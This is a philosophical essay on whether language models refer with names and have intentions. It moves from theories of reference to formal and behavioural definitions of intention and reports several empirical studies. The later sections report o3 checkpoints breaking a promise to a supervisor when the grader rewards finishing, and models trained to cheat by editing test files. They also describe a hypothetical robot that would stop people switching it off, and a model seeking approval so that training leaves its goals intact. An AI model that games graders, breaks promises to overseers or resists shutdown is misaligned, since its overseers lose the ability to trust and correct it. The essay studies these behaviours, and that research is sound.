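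Mandelkern and Linzen treat whether a model belongs to the community as the central question, and they don't claim to settle it. They argue that referring requires at most an implicit intention to use the name in line with its history in one's community, which we readily credit to small children who couldn't explain what reference is. The required intention can't be to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, because then Luke would have referred to Gödel. They leave open whether models have the implicit intention, and warn against asking more of a model than of a child.

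The Izzy example shows that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference, which is its main purpose. But Izzy is a person who wants to get out, so we readily credit him with the implicit intention. The example can't show that something with no intentions could belong to a speech community. Ostertag's objection therefore stands, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who accept that history helps to fix reference, raise it too.

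### Design in place of intention

Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states, at least not in the sense in which people do, and looks for a substitute for speakers' intentions. Kripke's condition is meant to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. People keep them in line by intending to, and Koch thinks a model's design can do this instead, because developers build models to pick up words from text and go on using them as the text did. He claims only that the word "Aristotle" in the output refers to Aristotle, and leaves aside whom the chatbot itself might be referring to.

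Wheeler replies that this misdescribes training, because the training text supplies only data about which words tend to follow which. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in his philosophy books, where it makes no difference that Kant meant something by his sentences. He cites ChatGPT's account of how it works as evidence, but that account is weak support because it repeats what people have published about such systems. The comparison also understates what a model gets from text. If every book about Aristotle had been about somebody else, the count of "and" would be the same, but a model trained on those books would continue "Aristotle was born in" differently. Wheeler also allows that the finished system has implicitly taken in a conception of the world.

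A harder problem for Koch is that many people can share a name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, arguing against a different causal theory, point out that millions of people are called Muhammad. They worry that a chatbot telling one of them his credit score would refer to a famous boxer instead. "Aristotle" is also the first name of the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. If the design keeps the chatbot's use of the name in line with earlier uses, the design alone still doesn't determine which earlier uses those are, though the rest of the conversation usually does.

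Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls Koch's reliance on a causal theory needlessly controversial and proposes an alternative inspired by J. L. Austin, who founded the theory of speech acts. Koch (2025), in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, defends the causal approach.

### Dropping the condition

Pepp (2025) thinks Kripke's condition was a mistake. *Reference without intentions in large language models* defends what Millière and Buckner call an "austere" account, on which mechanical repetition can pass on a name's reference. Part of the evidence is that people sometimes refer to things involuntarily, and that children use names competently at an early age. If a toddler repeats "Grandma" after her mother, the word surely refers to her grandmother, whatever the toddler intends about reference.

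The aardvark then needs a different explanation, and the obvious one is that its owner gave the name a new bearer. We can say that repeating a name preserves its reference unless somebody changes it. This seems better than Kripke's condition because it requires an intention only where something new happens. It also allows a chatbot's "Aristotle" to refer to Aristotle without the chatbot intending to preserve the name's reference.

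Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, offers an explanation of why chatbots' words can still seem empty. A *subjectivist* view holds that words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them, while a *consumerist* view holds that they get it from the language, which speakers use but did not make. Pepp thinks that human language has both kinds of meaning and that a model's output has only the consumerist kind. People who look only for the subjectivist kind find none in the output and conclude that its meaning is an illusion.

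The philosopher Emma Borg similarly holds, according to Millière and Buckner, that inherited causal links give a model's words content through *deference* to the linguistic community, although the model lacks the original intentionality that agency or conscious understanding would require. The community's use can set the standard for a word even when nobody is deferring, though "deference" is then an odd term. If a chatbot labels a photograph of an elm "beech", the label is wrong because English speakers use "beech" for a different tree.

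Borg means *type-level* content, which belongs to the English word or sentence in general and not to one particular use of it. This covers nearly all we want for "beech" but very little for "she", since the general meaning of "she" is only that somebody is female.

### What the designers intended

Wheeler agrees that a chatbot's sentences can be true, but attributes this to its designers. He compares the chatbot to a thermostat's display, which can be right or wrong because of what people designed it to show. He argues that designers likewise built ChatGPT to produce true sentences that are relevant to people's questions, and that they succeeded. He adds that a language model formed by chance, like Swampman, wouldn't produce anything true or false.

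But the thermostat's designers also supplied a rule that pairs readings with temperatures, and nobody wrote such a rule for ChatGPT's "Aristotle". ChatGPT's designers can't give the name a meaning by aiming for true outputs, because a sentence has to mean something before anyone can design a system to make it true. If they aim for truths *in English*, they rely on a meaning that "Aristotle" already has.

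Wheeler also suggests that ChatGPT handles names roughly as Searle's old theory said people do, associating each with a detailed set of descriptions. This raises the Peano problem again. Suppose a model learned the name "Peano" only from texts that credit Peano with Gödel's proof. If the descriptions fixed the reference, the model's sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" would be a true claim about Gödel, when it is plainly a false one about Peano.

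### Libraries and photocopiers

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a cultural technology, like printing. In their version, which they call *bibliotechnism*, a model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, and any meaning in its output is *derivative*, in that it depends on what people meant in the text the model learned from. Similarly, if a page about Shakespeare blows into a broken photocopier and the machine copies it by accident, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare.

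A language model, unlike a photocopier, writes new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald explain how new sentences can have derivative meaning by comparing simpler programs. One copies single words at random from a collection of texts. Each word keeps its meaning, but they judge that if the words happen to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the string as a whole means nothing. Another program replaces the names in a sentence with others. Its output "Plato was born in 1564" is false, so it must mean something, even if nobody has ever had that thought. The difference is that the second program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.

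A model must preserve more than grammatical structure, because a string such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. One proposal is that the crucial feature is *intelligibility*, which a string has if it can be understood by the conventions of the language. A model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. This dependence is the "glue" that makes the copied words into a sentence.

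Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model responds only to statistics. If a community's language had the same sentences as English, in the same proportions, but with very different meanings, a model trained on its texts would end up exactly like ours. That is true, but a photocopier would also produce the same marks from that community's books as from ours, and its copies would mean what the originals meant there. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, so this argument can't show that a model's text has none.

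### A name for something new

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for their own view. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts and describe it. The chatbot draws a boat with a slanting stroke for a sail and a small star for a flag. It calls the sail "Torvin" and the flag "Pell", and adds, "Pell is above Torvin." This sentence seems true. But the sail didn't exist until the chatbot drew it, so there was no earlier use of "Torvin" for that sail for the model to copy. They call this the *novel reference problem*. They didn't test whether models could do the task, but expected that they could and argued from that assumption.

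Lederman and Mahowald look for other people whose attitudes could supply the reference:

- *People who rate answers in training.* Models that have never had this training already produce text that seems meaningful.
- *Designers.* Two teams might build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model could produce meaningful text.
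- *Readers.* They find this the most promising suggestion, but a reader could make equally good sense of the same words if the wind had blown them into the sand.

They also reject the user as a source, for a reason that depends on what prompts contribute in general.

Lederman and Mahowald's preferred solution is that the model has intentions. If we suppose that it intends "Torvin" to stand for the sail, we can predict that, when asked to make Torvin taller, it will extend the slanting stroke and leave the star alone. Interpretationists think that a system has whatever intentions best explain its behaviour, so for them this is direct evidence that the model has that intention. Lederman and Mahowald stress that the model needn't be conscious or very clever, since rabbits and spiders have intentions too. They claim only that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more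 confident that models have intentions.

Pepp's answer requires less. Pepp suggests, as Millière and Buckner report, that naming something new depends on *basic reference*, a capacity to have a particular object in mind that doesn't depend on language. A model might have this capacity because of how it processes its input and its earlier output. The boat is a good example because software feeds the drawing back into the model as part of the text, which gives the model far more direct contact with the sail than it has with Aristotle.

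The two solutions require different evidence. Lederman and Mahowald's depends on how well an intention explains the chatbot's behaviour, while for Pepp's it should matter whether some state inside the model keeps track of that particular stroke. A system that answered every question about Torvin correctly by working out each time what the name probably stood for could pass the first test and fail the second.

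Stone and Stojnić think that neither solution is necessary. They imagine a friend who draws a rooster and a frog and says, "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", although he meant to name them the other way round. On their view, Ted is still the rooster, because the sentence that introduced the name settles who has it. This account works well if the chatbot's output includes "I'll call the sail Torvin". The ordinary rules of English determine that "the sail" refers to the slanting stroke, and "Torvin" gets its reference from those words. The account works less well if the chatbot starts using the name without introducing it and writes "Torvin is longer than Pell", since several pairs of lines in the picture might fit that sentence.

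### What a prompt settles

Users do much to determine what a reply is about. Before Guinzburg sent ChatGPT her essays, it told her to send over "those pieces", and when she asked how it would know which were strongest, it answered "by reading them". Stone and Stojnić point out that no designer had decided that either phrase would refer to her essays. On their account, a pronoun refers to the most prominent thing in the conversation that fits it, and her request had made her essays prominent. Similarly, if a user asks which shipping magnate married Jacqueline Kennedy, "Aristotle" in the reply refers to Onassis. A user can also apply the name to something new. If she says that her aardvark is called Aristotle and asks what to feed him, "Aristotle needs insects" is about the aardvark.

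The reference of a chatbot's answer depends mostly on what the user wrote, not on what she had in mind. Suppose she is thinking of Aristotle Onassis but types "When was Aristotle born?", and the chatbot answers "Aristotle was born in 384 BC." If her private intention fixed the reference, this would be a false statement about Onassis. It is more natural to say that the statement is about the philosopher and true, and that she should have asked a clearer question.

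A user's intention can also be general. Before seeing the reply, someone who asks for a picture with named parts may intend each name to refer to whatever part the reply assigns it to. Lederman and Mahowald accept that this might explain real conversations, but they object that a program stringing random words together might produce the same request. They think the chatbot's names would still refer to parts of its picture, even though no user intended anything. This seems right, since the model would process the words in the same way. But on their own view of random strings, the "request" wouldn't be a meaningful sentence. The case therefore shows that a reply can refer without a user's intention, and even without a meaningful question.

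A prompt leaves most of the reply's content open. The question "Who taught Aristotle?" settles the topic and what would count as a relevant answer, but not whether the chatbot outputs "Plato" or "Socrates". If it outputs "Socrates", the reply is false because of who that name refers to, which the user had no part in choosing.

### Who was Marion Starlight?

The accounts disagree most clearly about a guessing game that Lederman and Mahowald played with ChatGPT. They asked it to pick a historical person and give facts about that person under a made-up name, without revealing who it was. It described a "Marion Starlight" who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction of 1794. Lederman and Mahowald took this to be Maximilien Robespierre. Stone and Stojnić imagine a human friend who has muddled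 the history and gives much the same description while thinking of Paul Barras. They hold that the friend's text is still about Robespierre.

Now suppose that the user gives up and asks for the answer, and the chatbot outputs "Paul Barras". Whom did "Marion Starlight" refer to?

| Account | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald | Whoever best explains the chatbot's behaviour as a whole. The clues favour Robespierre and the final answer favours Barras, so further questions could tip the balance. |
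| Pepp | Whoever the system had in mind when it introduced the name, if it had anyone in mind. |
| Stone and Stojnić | Robespierre, because the text fits him. |
| Wheeler | Probably Robespierre, if a chatbot's names work like sets of descriptions. |
| Koch | Nothing about the first use, because there is no earlier use for the design to continue. |
| Mandelkern and Linzen; Borg | Nothing from the community's use of the name, because it has none. |
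| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Nobody, because the chatbot has no intention to refer to anyone. |

The rules of the game count against Stone and Stojnić's view here. The name requested in the prompt is that of *the person picked*. If a friend had picked Barras, a player who guessed Robespierre would have been wrong, and could fairly complain that the clues were false. So if something in the model had fixed the pick as Barras before the model produced the clues, those clues were about Barras and were false.

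But perhaps no person had been picked, and a different random draw at the end might have given "Robespierre". In that case, only the clues could determine whom the name refers to. They may not be enough, because Louis de Saint-Just sat on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day.

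## Inferring what a system intends from what it does

Several accounts of whom "Marion Starlight" referred to depend on what the chatbot was trying to do, and its final answer is weak evidence about that. We often learn more about what people are trying to do by watching them than by listening to what they say. If a man goes through one pocket after another and stops when he finds his keys, he was looking for his keys. Computer scientists have tried to make this kind of reasoning precise enough to apply to machines.

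### Choice with commitment

The usual starting point is Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), which puts much of Bratman's theory of plans into formal logic. They build intentions out of beliefs and choices. An agent has a *persistent goal* that something be so if

1. it has chosen that this will be so later,
2. it believes that it isn't so yet, and
3. it won't drop the goal until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible.

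To intend an action is to have a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents. If a man intends to smash a vase but then trips and smashes it by accident, he hasn't achieved this goal, because he didn't believe that he was about to smash it.

*Cohen and Levesque*, a 1994 summary, lists seven things the pair wanted a theory of intention to respect. They include Bratman's points about finding means and avoiding conflicts, as well as a tendency to try again after failing. The definition of a persistent goal ensures this tendency, because an agent that has failed keeps the goal if it still thinks success is possible.

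In 1992, Munindar Singh pointed out some odd results of the logic. One is that nobody can intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. A visitor who has just knocked on a door can't have the persistent goal of having just knocked, because she already has. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger repair this in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* by tying each action to an expected result. A lumberjack can intend a second chop because he expects it to make a deeper cut than the first. Singh also showed that, on the theory's assumptions, a persistent goal could come true without the agent doing anything about it. Creel and colleagues block this by assuming that agents don't put things off forever.

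Cohen and Levesque offered their principles as "specifications for artificial agents", and they work well for hand-programmed agents. An engineer could give the warehouse robot an explicit list of intentions and a rule that deletes "reach shelf 7" only when the robot records that it has arrived or that the shelf can't be reached. Anybody could read the list and check the rule. Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) suits the same kind of design, although it treats intention as a basic state, like belief and desire, rather than defining it in terms of them.

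Nobody writes such a list for a trained network. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, complain that these frameworks usually treat intention as a basic notion and are hard to combine with learning from data. The first complaint is fairer to Rao and Georgeff than to Cohen and Levesque, who do define intention. But we can use their definition to work out what a network intends only if we already know which of its states are beliefs and choices, and finding that out may be just as hard.

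### If the outcome were certain anyway

Ward and colleagues infer an agent's intentions by asking what it would do if it didn't need to act. Suppose the woman building a chair learns that her father is bringing her son an equally good one. If she stops, she was working to get her son a chair. If she carries on, she had some other reason, such as enjoying carpentry.

On their definition, an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. This separates aims from side effects. The woman didn't intend to cover the garage floor in dust, because sawing would still have been her best option if the dust had been guaranteed.

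The simple version fails when an agent has several reasons. Suppose a woman gives to charity to help people, to look generous and to pay less tax, and none of these reasons would have been enough by itself. If the tax saving alone were guaranteed, she would still prefer giving to keeping her money, so the simple version implies that she didn't intend to save tax. Ward and colleagues therefore allow us to guarantee a set of outcomes together. They also require the set to be *minimal*, meaning that no outcome can be left out. Otherwise we could add the charity's newsletter to the set, and she would count as giving in order to receive it.

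The definition needs a similar restriction to exclude outcomes that happen by luck. In their example, a spy sends false signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. Sometimes a signal doesn't arrive, and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it enters the minefield anyway, the spy gets what he wanted without causing it. So the definition also specifies the circumstances in which we guarantee the outcome, and again it must include none that we could leave out.

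To state this formally, we need the idea of a *policy*, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. Let π be the agent's actual policy and π′ an alternative. EU stands for expected utility, the average value of the results to the agent, weighted by how probable they are. Y is a set of outcomes and W a set of circumstances. The condition is:

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed in W as it would be under π)

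The left side of the inequality is what the agent expects from what it does. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in Y would happen anyway. An agent intentionally causes an outcome in certain circumstances if the outcome is in some Y and the circumstances are in some W that together satisfy the inequality, and no smaller Y or W would satisfy it.

Both sides depend on the agent's view of what causes what, so the nephew who accidentally ran over his uncle didn't intend to kill the pedestrian. The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and work the machine, because it would skip either step if someone else had already done it. If people might switch it off before it finishes, it also intends to stop them.

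### What the definition repairs

Ward and colleagues developed their definition from a two-stage one in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). An agent intends to *affect* something, such as whether a patient lives, if it passes roughly the test above. It intends to *bring about* a particular result if it passes that test and, in addition, the result is possible under its policy and no other possible result would be better for it. The second stage explains why a surgeon whose patient dies during a risky operation didn't intend his death, although she intended to affect whether he lived.

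The older definition has a problem when the agent can't influence the best result. For example, a program that recommends videos might get credit when people watch them. It gets the most credit when a user falls asleep and leaves the app running, but its recommendations don't make anybody fall asleep. The older definition implies that the program intends users to fall asleep with the app running, because that is the best result, and that it doesn't intend the ordinary viewing it works to produce.

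Ward and colleagues reverse both verdicts. A sleeping user would have left the app running whatever the program recommended, so guaranteeing that outcome adds nothing to the value of any alternative, and the minimality condition excludes it. They also prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world.

### A worked example

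The same program illustrates the inequality, if we leave out the sleepers. Half the users like only comedy, half like only drama, and the program can distinguish the two groups. It can also recommend addictive videos, which everybody watches. Its utility is 1 when a user watches and 0 otherwise. Suppose it recommends addictive videos to everyone, so its expected utility is 1.

To test whether the program intended drama lovers to watch, we can compare its policy with always recommending comedy. Comedy lovers would watch and drama lovers wouldn't, so the alternative is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If drama lovers were certain to watch anyway, the alternative would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, which is as much as the program gets now. The inequality then holds, since 1 ≤ 1. Without that guarantee, it fails, since 1 is greater than 0.5, so we have guaranteed no more than necessary. The program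 therefore intended drama lovers to watch.

With a different alternative, the answer changes:

| Alternative policy | Expected utility | What we must guarantee to raise it to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always comedy | 0.5 | Drama lovers watch |
| Always drama | 0.5 | Comedy lovers watch |
| Give each user the kind they dislike | 0 | Everybody watches |
| Give each user the kind they like | 1 | Nothing |

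When the last policy is the alternative, the program didn't intend anyone to watch, because matching people's tastes would have worked just as well without any guarantee. Ward and colleagues conclude simply that the program intends people to watch. That is the natural answer, but it depends on leaving this alternative out of the comparison.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already noticed this kind of dependence. In one of their examples, a man can take a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, or one that pays the same and pleases his parents. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing her 3 and pleasing them 2, with 1 subtracted for doing either job. He takes the first, which is worth 7 (5 + 3 − 1). Compared with having no job, which is worth 0, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, because staying at home would be at least as good only if it also gave him both (5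 + 3 = 8). Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way.

Defining intention relative to an alternative action is reasonable, because we often explain why somebody did one thing *rather than another*. But it causes a problem if a regulator wants to know whether a program intended to keep people watching, because the company could avoid a finding of intent by choosing a convenient comparison. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing an action with doing nothing, with what people expected the agent to do, or with what society regards as the moral choice. These suggestions are sensible, but they can give different answers, so somebody still has to choose between them.

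Whoever builds the model also decides when an agent has any alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that Davidson's nervous climber didn't intend to let go of the rope because he could do nothing else at the moment his grip loosened. The verdict is right, but it comes from how they describe the case, not from the formula.

### Changing the outcome and watching

To use the inequality, we have to know what an agent values and believes, but with a trained system that is usually what we are trying to find out. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which observers make an outcome certain and see whether the system changes its behaviour. If it does, the system intended the outcome.

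The two versions provably agree if the agent always finds the best policy, however its surroundings change, and uses its actual policy only when that is strictly better than the alternative. The second condition matters in practice because a system may have intended an outcome even if guaranteeing that outcome wouldn't change its behaviour. If everybody were certain to watch, for example, the recommender would do equally well whatever it showed, so it might go on showing addictive videos.

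Ward and colleagues' first test used existing experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the network ignored it and ran to the end, even with the coin directly in front of it. Ward and colleagues infer that the network hadn't intended to get the coin, or at least that the coin alone wasn't reason enough for what it did. Another network, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when a coin was in front of it, so they conclude that this one did intend to get the coin.

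We couldn't have told the two networks apart on the original levels, because running to the end also meant collecting the coin. Moving the coin revealed the difference, and moving the yellow sign would similarly help show what goal the warehouse robot is pursuing.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. They told it to make a user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the question already mentioned a banana, it dropped the hints and agreed that a banana was a good choice, but it kept hinting if the question mentioned an apple instead. A person playing the game would behave the same way. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user toward saying "monkey" first.

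In another test, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the researchers added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised him to chew an aspirin unless he was allergic. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to get help.

In one test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, when a user asked it to, but refused when the researchers added "I already know how to make C-4". Guaranteeing that the user had the knowledge changed what GPT-4 did, so the behavioural definition implies, apparently wrongly, that it had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the extra sentence named it. Alternatively, it may have known what they were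 for, and the sentence led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. They think the definition may be right in that case.

That concedes too much, because even if GPT-4 knew what it was translating, the user's learning to make explosives could have been a side effect of being helpful. On either reading, the added sentence both guaranteed an outcome and drew attention to explosives. The aspirin test has a milder form of the same problem, since good advice changes when an ambulance is on the way. Unlike the coin test, in which researchers changed the game itself, the chatbot tests changed the message the system was answering.

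### Graders and users

The clearest recent evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study that keeps the crucial information out of the prompt. It asks whether models try to do what people want or what will get them a high score. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards results, developers call the program that scores a model's attempts a *grader*. A model that aims to satisfy the grader and one that aims to satisfy users behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want.

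The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's grader favoured one programming style and users favoured another. The two styles might be, for instance, building a list with a one-line "comprehension" and building it with a longer loop. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Neither set of documents described models acting on the preferences, so the copies couldn't just imitate what they had read.

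Then they gave both copies programming tasks that didn't mention the preferences. The measure is a subtraction:

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops) − (rate of comprehensions when users prefer them and the grader prefers loops)

A model that always followed the grader would score 100 percentage points, and one that always followed users would score −100. A model whose style didn't depend on either would score 0. (For most comparisons, they use log-odds, which prevent a habit that is already very common or very rare from hiding a change.)

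Reversing both preferences at once solved a problem from earlier attempts. A model that learns only that the grader likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write comprehensions to please the users. The preferences were not stated in the prompt because a model might not believe them or might recognise a test. In one example, a model that was shown the preferences reasoned that it should side with users *because graders would reward that*.

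The researchers first tested the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. For the grader-pleasing version, for example, the gap between grader and users was 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame that version's training more than the measurement, since the original model already favoured the grader and the training had moved it towards users. That explanation is plausible, but it implies that changes in the gap are more trustworthy than its size in any one model.

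They then tested four *checkpoints*, copies saved at different stages in the training of OpenAI's o3. The checkpoints came from a run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so they aren't the model that OpenAI released. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the later checkpoints followed the grader more when the documents set it against users, the leadership or, as a control, European law. When the documents set two of those others against each other, the gap between the two changed comparatively little across checkpoints. So the later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to authorities in general.

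In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. Some documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and a leadership that wanted honesty, and others reversed this. The model broke its promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants tasks finished | Gap |
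|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's sensitivity also showed up in a task that tempted it to falsify regulatory reports.

As a further check, Højmark and colleagues used two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their work. On list-building, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. This fits Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more strongly. The documents never mentioned cheating, so the models seem to have learned something more general than editing test files.

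This is better evidence of an aim than anything in the GPT-4 tests. A model that only had a habit of breaking promises would keep breaking them after learning that the grader rewards honesty. The late checkpoint mostly stopped, which suggests its behaviour depended on a belief about what the grader would reward. But the evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the researchers assume that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. They also had to refine the documents a good deal before the method worked. If another model showed no gap, it would be hard to tell whether it wasn't trying to satisfy the grader or hadn't absorbed the documents.

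### A useless key

In another study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how steadily a model pursues a goal that people give it. They had the open model GPT-OSS-20B move one step at a time toward a goal in a grid of squares, which it could see in full as text. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. For each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, they made 10 grids and ran the model 10 times on each.

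The model chose the best available step 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It was always right in open grids and right 67% of the time in mazes. These errors don't show that its drive to reach the goal was weaker in mazes, since an agent can want to reach a place just as much and still get lost. The researchers also rotated the grids, reflected them, transposed them, and swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes makes a grid harder, and none had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. So it wasn't just following a habit such as moving down and to the right.

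In other grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, which it did successfully in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken steps were towards the key. In a third design, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% when the same grid had no key.

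Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model went for the useless key because the instruction to reach the goal was competing with an association from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. But the model might also have believed that it needed the key, or have had a second aim of collecting it. Starting the game with the key in hand could help distinguish these explanations. The detours should stop if the model wrongly believed that it needed the key, but might continue if it was just drawn to keys.

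### Thermostats, rival aims and promises

The behavioural definition applies to far too many things. If somebody lights a fire, the room gets warm without the boiler, and the thermostat leaves the boiler off. The thermostat acts differently when the warmth is guaranteed, so by this definition it intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition may cover any system that adapts, but reply that the definition is more appropriate the better we can treat the system as a rational agent. That makes intention a matter of degree, which seems fair. But the conditions that Cohen and Levesque took from Bratman exclude the thermostat much more clearly, because it doesn't look for another way to heat the room when the boiler breaks, and it has no other plans that could conflict with this one. A model that fetches a key when it finds a door in its way meets at least one of these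 conditions.

Even when a system clearly has some aim, several aims can fit everything it has done. Arghal and colleagues note that an observer who can design new environments could in principle identify an agent's goal, but only on strong assumptions, including that the agent acts optimally and keeps the same goal in each new environment. Language models don't meet these assumptions. Researchers can distinguish two aims only if they think of both and find a situation where the aims lead to different behaviour.

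The o3 results are consistent with two such aims. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might want approval so that training doesn't change its other goals. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure doesn't distinguish these, because a model of either kind does what it thinks the grader rewards. The two kinds of model would behave differently once approval no longer protected the other goals, but a researcher who didn't know what those goals were might not recognise when that happened.

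A system can also have an aim without having a communicative intention. Even if GPT-4 was trying to make the user say "banana", it could succeed without wanting the user to recognise this aim, just as someone can plant a handkerchief for a detective to find without wanting the detective to know it was planted. Grice's analysis of meaning requires the speaker to want the audience to recognise the aim, and none of these experiments tested for that.

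The broken promises don't show that the model wanted the supervisor to take its words as a commitment, although a person who promised never to use the tool and then used it would probably have been lying and have wanted this. The task required the promise, so the aim of finishing the task is enough to explain why the model produced those words. To test whether the supervisor's reaction mattered, researchers could train a copy of the model on documents saying that supervisors never read such promises, and see whether it still hid what it had done. If it stopped, that would be some evidence that the model had been trying to affect what the supervisor believed, though it wouldn't show that the model had wanted the supervisor to recognise an intention.

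## Evidence from inside language models

A chatbot finishing a rhyming couplet could write the second line one word at a time and look for a rhyme at the end, or it could pick the rhyme first and write towards it. Both methods might produce the same line, so we can't tell from the couplet which one the chatbot used. Researchers can sometimes find out by recording the network's internal activity, changing part of it, and seeing what it writes instead.

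An internal state that resembled an intention would represent an outcome that didn't exist yet and help to bring it about, as the woman's decision to build a chair did. It would also shape the steps toward that outcome and persist when something got in the way.

### Williams's five properties

The philosopher Iwan Williams assesses language models against a longer list in his paper *Intention-like Representations in Language Models?*, which he explains in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*. He takes five properties from the philosophical literature, and relies heavily on Bratman for the last two:

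- *Directive function.* The state's job is to make the world fit its content, like the shopper's list and unlike the detective's.
- *Distality.* Intentions can be about the next second, like an intention to click one's fingers, or about retiring in thirty years.
- *Abstraction.* An intention can leave details open. Someone can intend to get a well-paid job without having decided which.
- *Commitment.* An intention settles on one of several incompatible options, and people don't reopen the question without a reason.
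- *Planning.* An intention leads to further intentions about means, and rules out others that conflict with it.

Williams doesn't expect a clear yes-or-no answer. If a state has only some of these properties, he thinks it may be more informative to say which ones than to force the state into a category.

His first candidates are *function vectors*. Given the input "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a language model will probably continue with "down". Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found patterns of internal activity that help explain this. One pattern makes a model produce opposites. When the researchers add it while the model is processing the word "common", with no examples to follow, the model outputs "rare". Other patterns make the model translate into Spanish or name a country's capital.

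Such a pattern helps to cause what it seems to represent. It is fairly abstract, since "give the opposite" leaves open which word to produce, but it may still depend on the format of the question. A person who intends to name an opposite has much the same intention whether she writes the answer or ticks a box. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and found that the two were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions. They also found other patterns that were more stable across formats.

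### The rabbit couplet

Williams's second case comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (March 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see how it did this, they built a simplified stand-in that imitated the model's components but had far fewer parts active at once. They could then work out what many of these parts, called *features*, responded to or caused.

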